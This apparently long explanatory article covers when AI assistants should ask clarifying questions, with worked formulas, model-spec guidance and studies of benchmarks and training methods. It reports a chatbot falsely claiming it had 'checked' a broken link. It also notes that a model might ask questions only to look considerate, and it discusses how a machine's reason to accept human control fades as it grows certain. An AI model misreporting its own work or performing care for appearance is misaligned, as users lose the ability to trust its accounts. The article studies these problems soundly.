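V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

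Here h is the conversation so far, a is a question the assistant could ask, o is the user's answer, y is a possible result, and U(y) is what that result is worth to the user. E is a probability-weighted average over whatever the assistant doesn't know. The last term is the best the assistant can expect if it acts now. The term before it is the best it can expect if it hears the answer first, averaged over the answers the user might give.

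Suppose, with invented numbers, that "next Friday" means one date with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The right booking is worth 1 to Ana and the wrong one 0.2. If the assistant guesses the likelier date, it can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it asks and Ana answers, it gets 1. The question is therefore worth 0.32, and the assistant should ask if the question costs her less than that. Two changes to the story lower the threshold:

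| | Chance that the guess is right | Worth of a wrong booking | Expected worth of guessing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's message alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| She has mentioned that her mother is babysitting on the 13th | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| The message alone, but she can easily change the booking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When there are two readings and the answer is reliable, the formula reduces to the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess. If Ana would give up a tenth of the booking's value (0.1) to avoid a question, the assistant should ask in the first case and guess in the other two.

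A question is useless if every answer would lead to the same action. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food probably matters more for most purposes, but the table matters more for a furniture catalogue. A question can also be useful mainly for the follow-up it allows. The answer to "Is it a special occasion?" may not change a booking, but if the occasion is a birthday, the assistant has a reason to ask about a cake.

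A yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer than an open one, and some systems that generate designs already switch between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions depending on how the user responds.

However, the assistant has to estimate all of these numbers. If it has considered only one reading of the request, it will put the chance of being right near 1 and conclude that asking is pointless. Richter and Papadakis found this false certainty when models repeatedly wrote the same wrong program. The cost of a mistake also depends on the user's plans, which the assistant may not know. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding what to consider than for calculating an exact threshold. Builders can still estimate parts of it from their logs, such as how often users reverse a particular guess and how often they leave when the assistant asks about it.

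### Asking, assuming, offering or just acting

Asking and guessing silently are not the only options:

| What the assistant does | What Ana sees | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | "Friday 6 March or Friday 13 March?" | The readings lead to very different results, mistakes are hard to undo, and she is there to answer |
| States an assumption and proceeds | "Booked for Friday 6 March. If you meant the 13th, I can change it." | One reading is likelier, and she will see the assumption in time |
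| Offers alternatives | "There's a table at 8:30 on both the 6th and the 13th." | Preparing both is cheap, or she needs to see the options before she can choose |
| Proceeds silently | "Booked." | Almost any choice would suit her |

Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the confirmation gives the date, and Ana spots a wrong one three times out of four. A wrong booking is worth 0.8 if she catches it and 0.2 if she doesn't, for an average of 0.65. The value of asking first then falls from 0.32 to 0.14, but it stays at 0.32 if she never reads confirmations.

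Offering alternatives is easy when the result is a single figure, but a second version of a twenty-page report gives the user much more to read. Alternatives are harder still to offer for actions. An assistant could book both Fridays and cancel one later, but until then the restaurant would be holding a table that nobody will use. The formula includes only the result's value to the user, so a builder has to account separately for the burden on other people.

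Assistants have to make most small choices without mentioning them. If the reply to Ana listed every assumption, including an indoor table and ordinary chairs, she would probably stop reading before she reached the date.

An assistant should also check whether it can find the answer without asking her. It can look up which nights the restaurant is open, and if she has given it access to her messages, it may find the babysitting arrangement there. It can't look up whether she would rather sit by the window.

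### When a step can't be undone, or the user is away

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." It advised models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, ask questions where appropriate, and take extra care with actions such as deleting a file or sending an email.

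The desktop example also shows that the best time to ask isn't always at the start. The assistant could sort the files into folders without asking, since the user can easily move them back, and ask only before it deletes anything. By then it can ask a more specific question, such as whether to delete eleven duplicate photographs, and the user can look at them before answering.

On long tasks, both questions and mistakes waste more time. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to compare thirty holiday cottages and pay a deposit on the best one, then goes to bed. If it stops at midnight to ask whether she needs a cot, it loses the rest of the night, but if it guesses wrong, it may spend the night comparing the wrong cottages. It should ask its most important questions before she goes to bed. It can then collect prices and photographs, which it will need whatever she says, and prepare one shortlist with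 cots and another without. The deposit can wait until morning, unless she has told it to pay without checking and it is confident about what she wants.

### Why asking counts as aligned behaviour

AI researchers call an assistant aligned, roughly, if it pursues what people actually want from it. When the assistant is unsure what a person wants and the person knows, it has a reason to ask. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied this idea to interface design in 1999. His principles, as Pranav M R and colleagues recount, included accounting for uncertainty about a user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the important uncertainties, while considering the burden of asking. His example was LookOut, a program that estimated from an email whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It left the user alone when this was unlikely, asked when it was uncertain, and opened the calendar when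 it was confident.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues generalized the argument in 2016 with what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine receive the same score, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine therefore does better by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections.

The same reasoning applies to permission. Suppose an action is worth U to the person, and the machine isn't sure whether U is positive. If it acts, it can expect E[U]. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person allows only good actions, it can expect

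E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than either of the others. If U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 0.2 and letting the person decide is worth 0.6. The difference of 0.4 is the value of asking, with "May I?" as the question.

This gives a machine a reason to accept human control that doesn't depend on a separate rule, but that reason disappears as the machine becomes certain, even if it is wrong. It also weakens if the person makes poor decisions or misunderstands the question. The argument assumes that the machine is trying to maximise what the person values.

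Developers train language models partly on ratings of their replies, and mostly not through assistance games. If raters prefer full answers over clarifying questions, the model will learn to guess. A model could also learn to ask questions because they look considerate, so asking is only weak evidence of alignment. The evidence is stronger when a model asks mainly when the possible answers would change what it does, and then follows the answer it gets.

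### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec included a guideline telling models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who writes "quick, I'm boarding" has implicitly given the model a reason not to ask.

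The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses two opposite mistakes: following instructions only literally, and privately deciding "what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI's example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

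The new version also covers what a model infers from memory and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, it should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent might pay invoices automatically but ask before paying one with changed bank details. Under these rules, Ana's assistant should have considered whether her daughter's bedtime mattered for a dinner for two, or at least told her that it chose six o'clock because of the bedtime.

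Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The invoice example fits this criticism, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost any careful bookkeeper would check. It doesn't help much with an invoice that is 15% higher than usual. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so these rules describe what the company is aiming for.

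In its constitution, which it describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to what the formula recommends. Neither company sets a numerical threshold, so the model still has to judge when a question is worth asking.

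### How often chat assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. The paper defines a clarification as resolving something unclear in what the other person said, and a follow-up as seeking more information to build on something already understood.

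The figures come from English conversations with OpenAI models in two collections, WildChat and Bing Chat. WildChat users received free access to the models in return for sharing their chats, and Bing Chat was a large public service. Shaikh and colleagues also used MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant for another. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and the researchers checked its labels on a small sample.

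The "three times" figure compares users with models in the same chats, where users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. But in MultiWOZ, the people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 3%. So the models were no less likely to clarify than these human assistants. Users and assistants have different jobs, and a user faced with a long, confusing answer has more to clarify.

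The result for follow-ups is stronger. Users of the two AI services made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The conversations still aren't closely matched, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge. People in MultiWOZ mostly acted out bookings and enquiries, where an assistant naturally asks about the area or the number of guests.

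The models often said too much instead of asking. Shaikh and colleagues judged that 45% of the models' turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. For example, a model asked for a story might also supply a plan. This can cover several readings at once and is easy for a model, but the user has to read it all and find the part that fits.

Users who had just corrected or rephrased something also tended to do so again. In WildChat, the chance of a user doing this was 12% at the start and 30% after a turn in which they had already done it. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues see early failures as leading to later ones, which would make an early question more valuable. But the same pattern would appear if the model couldn't do the task, and then asking a question wouldn't help.

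The researchers then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. An assistant can answer some of these without asking a question, such as a request to convert one text type to another in the programming language Rust. Others call for a question first, such as "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon or someone editing a photograph. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that needed no question and about 2% of the rest. Their overall average was 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. A small Llama model's score rose to 54% when the researchers added a prompt telling it when to ask, based on a forecast of how the user would respond.

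These results clearly show that the models hardly ever asked, but they don't show that the models should have asked every time they didn't. The researchers chose the messages by predicting what users would do next, so a user's later question counts as a sign that the assistant should have asked one first. "What causes tailbone pain?" is among the messages marked as needing clarification, but many people would rather get a short list of causes straight away. All the models tested are also old now.

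### How often research and coding agents ask

A wrong guess wastes more work when an agent works for a long time before anyone sees the result. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations.

To find out what people leave out, they first asked three junior researchers to use such an agent for two weeks and rewrite any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question included information missing from the first version. The first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some first versions lacked more than one of these.

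Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the questions to two models built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and to GPT-5.4 with search tools. When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents did the following:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and proceeded | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
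| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Each range covers the three benchmarks. How often GPT-5.4 asked did depend on how much was missing. When only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases.

When all the details were removed from a question, the agents' scores for meeting the original question's requirements fell by 26% to 65%, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. The agents were giving well-supported answers to somewhat different questions, which a reader could easily miss. One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to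 0.42.

Other omissions did no harm. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema treatment, DR Tulu still covered those cases and kept its perfect score. Missing preferences mattered less than missing scope or terminology. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore probably ask about scope or an unclear term rather than format, though scoring that focuses on content may undervalue format.

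In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the serious gaps, while the ones they missed were often harmless. The difference therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. A fair comparison would have the same agent handle the same question with and without stating an assumption.

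The test's design also partly explains the low rates of asking. Nobody told the agents that a question might be incomplete, and no simulated user could answer their questions. The test did not include closed commercial research products, which may handle incomplete questions differently.

Wen and colleagues cite Ambig-SWE, a 2026 benchmark by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues that tests coding agents on real software problems with details removed. The agents had trouble telling complete tasks from incomplete ones, but they solved considerably more of the incomplete ones when they could ask a simulated user questions. Programming has one advantage over research here, because a failed test can reveal a wrong guess before the user sees the result, but only if somebody wrote a test for the missing detail.

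### Objections to asking

The most common complaint about questions is that they are annoying. The formula includes this in the cost of asking, but that cost shouldn't be the same for every question. The fifth question in a row annoys people more than the first, and people who have to confirm every step may start approving without reading, even when the question matters. The invoice agent avoids this by paying routine bills without asking, so its question about bank details stands out.

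Asking a question also gives the user back some of the work they wanted to hand off. This is worst when they can't do that work. The junior researchers may have left out technical terms because they didn't know them. If so, asking "Which technique do you mean?" wouldn't have helped, but offering two candidates with a plain description of each might have. Guessing can also create work for the user. Someone who finds the mistake only after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the request and wait for a new report. A builder should compare the user's total effort with and without the question, including any corrections.

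A question can steer the answer too. If an assistant asks Ana, "The 6th, right?", she may say yes without checking, like the café customer who accepted Earl Grey. If it asks whether she wants the "standard" or the "premium" menu, she may not realise she can order from neither. Naming both dates is better than proposing one, and a list of options should leave room for something else. But an open question isn't always fairer, because someone who doesn't know what is available may name whatever comes to mind. When the stakes are high, the assistant can describe what each option would lead to and let the user decide.

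Shaikh and colleagues also warn that questions may lead users to reveal sensitive information unintentionally. An assistant can limit this risk by asking only for what it needs. To book Ana's family dinner, for example, it needs to know when she has to be home, but not that she has a child.

Finally, an assistant can use questions to avoid work it should be able to do. It might ask which programming language to use when the attached file is in Python, or how old a patient is when the age is in the first line of the letter. A benchmark that gave credit for every question would reward this, which is why RIFTS includes messages where the right response is not to ask. To judge a particular question, a tester can first check whether the answer was already in the material the assistant had. If it wasn't, the tester can run the task several times with each plausible answer and compare the results.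 The question may have been worth asking if different answers change the result, as when "the 6th" and "the 13th" produce different bookings, but if the results are much the same, the assistant could have gone ahead without asking.

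## How assistants are trained to ask useful questions

Assistants seldom ask questions, partly because of how developers train them. Developers usually show raters a conversation with two possible replies and record which one the raters prefer. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

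The raters judge each reply without seeing what happens next. Suppose one reply to Ana is "Booked for Friday 6 March at 6 pm" and the other is "Do you mean the 6th or the 13th?" A rater doesn't know which Friday Ana has in mind, so the booking seems to complete the task, while the question seems to delay it.

### Evidence that ratings discourage questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models guess. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They searched UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of preferred and rejected replies for this kind of training, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The search counted every question, including any polite offers such as "Would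 you like an example?", so it doesn't show that the ratings penalised useful questions in particular.

They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and saved copies of it during training. Each copy wrote the supporter's next message in recorded emotional support chats. As preference training continued, the model's clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements matched the human supporter's less often (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89). Earlier training on example conversations had no such effect.

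The evidence that models also asked less often is weaker. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of Mistral's messages after preference training, but clarifying questions made up less than 1% before and after, which is too few to compare. In other models, which developers had trained on human ratings, these questions and acknowledgements fell by 7% or 12% on average, depending on the training method. So preference training seems to have harmed the timing of the models' questions more than their frequency. These models are old, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

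Instructing a model to ask questions didn't fix the timing either. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It still asked at quite different points than they did.

Benchmarks can also discourage assistants from asking questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where raters disagreed about which reply was better, and found that an underspecified prompt played a part in about a fifth of them. For example, when one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described the server, while the other acted as the server and waited for a command. Reward models and the language models used as benchmark judges tended to pick a clear winner even when raters were split, and some of the judges marked systems down for asking the user to clarify.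 A developer who uses such a benchmark to choose between two versions of an assistant may therefore pick the one that guesses instead of asking.

### Judging a question by what follows

To train an assistant to ask useful questions, researchers can judge each question after the user has answered it. Training takes many thousands of conversations, too many for people to take part in all of them, so researchers use another language model to simulate the user.

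Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, gave the simulated user a written profile that the assistant couldn't see. GPT-4 read the profile and wrote an ideal reply for that person, such as a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian who had asked for pasta. The assistant then held ten conversations about the same request, and the researchers kept the one with the highest value of

log p(g | t, s)

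Researchers chose which conversations to keep by the probability that the original model gave to the ideal reply, given the request and the conversation. Questions therefore earned credit for drawing out useful information, regardless of how they looked to a rater. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations they kept, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

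Training the model only on questions made it worse at answering, so the researchers added its own final replies to the training material. The training conversations all contained questions, so the model had no examples of when to answer straight away.

Zhang, Knox and Choi scored clarifying questions and direct answers on the same scale. They took real search queries to which several people had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. Suppose three of five users who ask about "football" mean the American game and two mean soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three users and scores 0.6. A question about which sport they mean can score 1.0 if the model then answers all five correctly. If all five mean the same sport, the question and the direct answer can both score 1.0, and the direct answer is preferred because it saves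 the user a turn.

Zhang, Knox and Choi also tested the usual single-reply ratings. They had three models propose questions, then trained each model on the questions that a standard reward model preferred. Scores for how well the final answers matched what users wanted changed by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points on a 100-point scale. When the models were instead trained on questions chosen by their outcomes, the scores rose by 6.9, 5.0 and 5.1 points. This is better evidence against single-reply ratings than the count of questions in UltraFeedback, though all three models were small and the tasks were short factual questions.

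Deciding when to ask was harder. One of the models made choices that matched people's labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from choosing at random. It was somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer a clear query directly.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the reward further into the conversation. For each possible reply m, they simulated the next few turns and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations:

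MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, simulated future)]

The score R combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks about the user's preferences. The code scored higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on task completion, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher on the reward based on the simulated future.

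In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, people were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one. They also spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with an untrained one instructed to ask questions, which they found repetitive.

But training also led to needless questions. On a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy on clear questions as high, but users would probably notice being asked for unnecessary clarification that often. The reward for engagement may have contributed, since a question can make a conversation more interactive without improving the result.

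### Rewarding the details that questions recover

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues applied the value of asking to training by hiding information on purpose, so that they knew exactly what a good question could recover. They used long descriptions of photographs, and their method has five steps:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details, such as "the background is a blue sky", and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
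2. The software hides between 1 and 15 details, with the more important ones more likely to go. A model rewrites the rest as a short request.
3. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, reads the request and asks a simulated user one question for each hidden detail, without knowing in advance how many there are. The simulated user has the full description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
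4. The assistant writes its own full description of the picture.
5. Another model checks that description for each hidden detail. The reward is the share it finds.

In symbols, with k hidden details and a check χᵢ that is 1 if the final description y contains detail i and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

r = (χ₁(y) + χ₂(y) + … + χₖ(y)) / k

One of their requests is for a picture of a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, in daytime, with two birds on a light pole. Eight details are hidden. The table shows two invented conversations about it:

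| Hidden detail | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is weathered | Recovered | Missed |
| It has a black outline | Missed | Missed |
| It shows a horse and buggy | Recovered | Recovered |
| They face right | Recovered | Missed |
| The sky is blue | Recovered | Recovered |
| There is a tree | Recovered | Missed |
| The light pole extends to the left | Missed | Missed |
| The birds sit apart | Missed | Missed |
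| Reward | 5/8 = 0.625 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The assistant holds 32 conversations about each request, and training compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. If the average is 0.40, conversation A's reward is 0.225 above it and conversation B's is 0.15 below, so training makes the assistant's words in A more likely and those in B less likely. If nearly all 32 descriptions include a blue sky because the request says "daytime", that detail raises the average too, so guessing it brings almost no advantage.

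Most people would say that the horse and buggy on the sign matters more than the tree, but this reward gives it no more weight. Pranav M R and colleagues also scored the results with weights for importance, and the comparisons came out the same. However, a language model chose those weights without information about what anyone wanted the picture for.

### What the training changed

With a simulated user who answered every question, the assistant recovered 27.7% of hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, which isn't a significant difference. The gain therefore came from the questions and how the assistant used the answers, not from better guessing. A second version, trained with simulated users who could stop answering at any time, gained 3.4 percentage points when it couldn't ask questions, but it was no better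 than the first version at dealing with impatient users.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, with their plan recorded in advance, of 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Each participant used the trained assistant in half of their rounds and the untrained one in the rest.

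| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the picture and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and got closer matches, but they read and wrote more. After training, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first request, using software that represents images as lists of numbers. It doesn't measure whether people could see the difference or were happier with the result.

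In Pranav M R and colleagues' analysis of question wording, the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the toy car was in a certain place, and more broad questions, such as "What should be included in the foreground?" This is evidence against their suggestion that the trained assistant may ask more precise questions. In the simulated conversations, 31% of the answers to the trained assistant contained at least two hidden details. The simulated user rarely volunteered anything off the topic, so this result wasn't simply a flaw in the simulation. Broad questions worked because the person answering could draw on the whole picture, and typing one long answer may be less trouble than typing five short ones.

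### Learning when to stop

In the study with people, the assistant kept asking questions until the participant ended the conversation or reached the limit, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would stop at the right time. In the simulations, the researchers also let the assistant decide when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as there were hidden details. Both trained versions tended to stop too early. With a patient user, the main version asked about 6.7 questions on average, compared with 8.6 when it had to ask one for each hidden detail. Recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when the assistant decided when to stop, across both versions and both kinds of simulated user.

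This isn't surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training. The assistant never practised deciding whether to ask another, and training didn't reward it for continuing or penalise it for wasting the user's time.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that separately rewards models for asking useful questions and for recognizing when to ask. The first reward depends on how much a question helps the model reach the correct answer, and the second on whether the request needed a question. Models trained with only the first reward asked useful questions but too few of them, while those trained with only the second asked about more of the unclear requests but with less productive questions. A developer who wants both skills should probably measure both, since a model can improve at one and stay poor at the other.

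### Questions that users can answer

A question can target the right information and still fail because the user doesn't have it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied this by having GPT-5 remove information from real software bug reports, then having models ask about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if its answer was in the full report but not in the shortened one.

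Four features were more common in answerable questions:

| What the question does | Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a specific fact | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Keeps the request small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
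| Asks for something the user can do | Run a named test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

A stack trace is the list of steps a program was running when it failed. Users can copy one without understanding it, but perhaps only the program's developers know the order in which its internal parts run. The differences between the two groups of questions were small, and a full report only partly shows what its writer knows. Still, the advice is easy to apply elsewhere. A medical assistant could ask a patient to read out the label on a box of tablets, which is easier than naming the type of drug.

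The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that asks its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether the report already answers the questions, whether the questions are specific to this report, whether the user could answer them, and whether they concern information that tends to help the agent. If a set of questions scores too low on one measure, it gets zero for that measure and the ones after it. Rewarding a successful repair would be more direct, but it would require the agent to attempt a long repair for every set of questions.

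| Questions from | Reports solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were about equally successful, differing by only three of the 250 reports, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved with the full report, but the agent could already reach more than half of that rate without asking any questions. CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information, which is a fairer measure.

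Part of the difference came from what the models asked about. Questions about what had gone wrong, such as error messages, made up 26% of CLARITI's questions and 10% of GPT-5's. In response to a report of unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, how an intermediate file encoded the spaces, which most people reporting such a fault wouldn't know.

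The reward for answerable questions seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the agent solved only 24.4% of the reports, hardly more than with no questions. Even with it, only 37% of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's, so there is plenty of room to ask fewer or better questions.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Each of these methods uses a language model in place of the user at some stage, and language models are unusually helpful users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for real customers. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real one would ask for help with "a return under Sarah".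 An assistant trained on messages like the simulated customer's gets little practice at noticing missing information.

Simulated users can also be better informed than the people they represent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated and real users at the same points in real conversations. One GPT-based simulator objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, and much less when the assistant disagreed with it. It also corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Real users were more likely to push back when the assistant challenged their position. A simulator with this flaw might correctly answer a question about a software fault when the person it represents would have no idea, or would confidently give the wrong version number. Instructions that limited the simulator's knowledge made it more realistic.

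Other comparisons have found similar gaps between simulated and real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found a large gap from real behaviour, which varied with the model and the kind of behaviour. Simulators with different habits came closer to real users when combined than each did alone.

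Differences between user simulators affect the assistants trained with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with a language model prompted to play a user did much worse with an unfamiliar simulator. An assistant trained with that other simulator handled both. Developers should therefore test an assistant with a different simulator from the one used in training, and then with people.

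Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulated user not to volunteer details, which avoided a common flaw. Their study with people is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can carry over to real users. But real participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better, which the simulation hadn't predicted. The simulated impatient user stopped after a random number of questions. The researchers suggest that real people may stop once they feel they have said enough, which a future simulator could imitate.

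### When there is no fixed answer to recover

All of these rewards need something to compare the result with, such as a photograph, a correct answer or a complete fault report. Ana's bedtime limit can serve this purpose because she knows it before anyone asks, but users have no answer in mind for many other details. Someone who wants a picture of a caution sign may not care whether the birds sit apart. The training still rewards the assistant for finding out, so it may ask about details that the user would gladly have left to it. Developers could correct this by marking some hidden details as unimportant to the user and reducing the reward for each question about them.

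People whose wishes form during the conversation are harder to simulate. The participants in the picture study could look at the photograph throughout, so "What should be included in the foreground?" always had an answer. The essay writer who wants "a unique tone" has no such reference and may answer a broad question with something invented on the spot. In training, that answer would count as recovered intent even if the writer regretted it on reading the draft.

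Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate work before deciding what they want, and that the study's results may not apply to such cases. CollabLLM's study came closer to testing them, because its participants began with only a rough idea of their document and rated the result themselves. A stricter test would let people take back earlier answers after seeing a draft and record how much of the final version they chose to keep.

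## How misunderstandings are corrected after the assistant has answered

An assistant that has learned to ask good questions will still guess wrong sometimes, and then the user has to notice the mistake and correct it. Ana did this when her assistant's confirmation showed 6 pm and she asked for 8:30 instead. Her correction was a third-position repair, like her "No, I meant for you" to Ben, and it worked easily because she named the new time.

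### What a correction has to change

Suppose Ana had written only "no, that's too early". The assistant had relied on the stored note about her daughter's bedtime, so it might now apologise and move the booking to 6:45, the latest dinner that would get Ana home in time. It would still be assuming that the bedtime matters for this dinner, and Ana would have to correct it again. Writing "My mother's babysitting, so any time after eight" would correct that assumption.

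The date is also a week too early, though Ana hasn't noticed. From "too early", the assistant can tell that something is wrong, but it has to work out which assumption to replace, what else depended on it, and what to leave alone.

A chat model receives Ana's correction along with her original request, the bedtime note and its own wrong reply. Any of these can still influence its next reply, because the model usually has no separate list of assumptions from which it can delete the mistaken one.

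In his master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) analysed 24 real chats in which users kept pointing out a chatbot's errors. In one, a user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop, and ChatGPT gave a link that didn't work. When the user asked it to try Acer's Japanese site, ChatGPT apologised and gave another wrong link. It changed the address each time but still assumed it could produce a working one. After another complaint, it suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability" because they resemble an explanation, but the model has no record of why it wrote the earlier reply. He chose the chats for their persistent errors, so they don't show how common such exchanges are.

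### Which models change their answers when challenged

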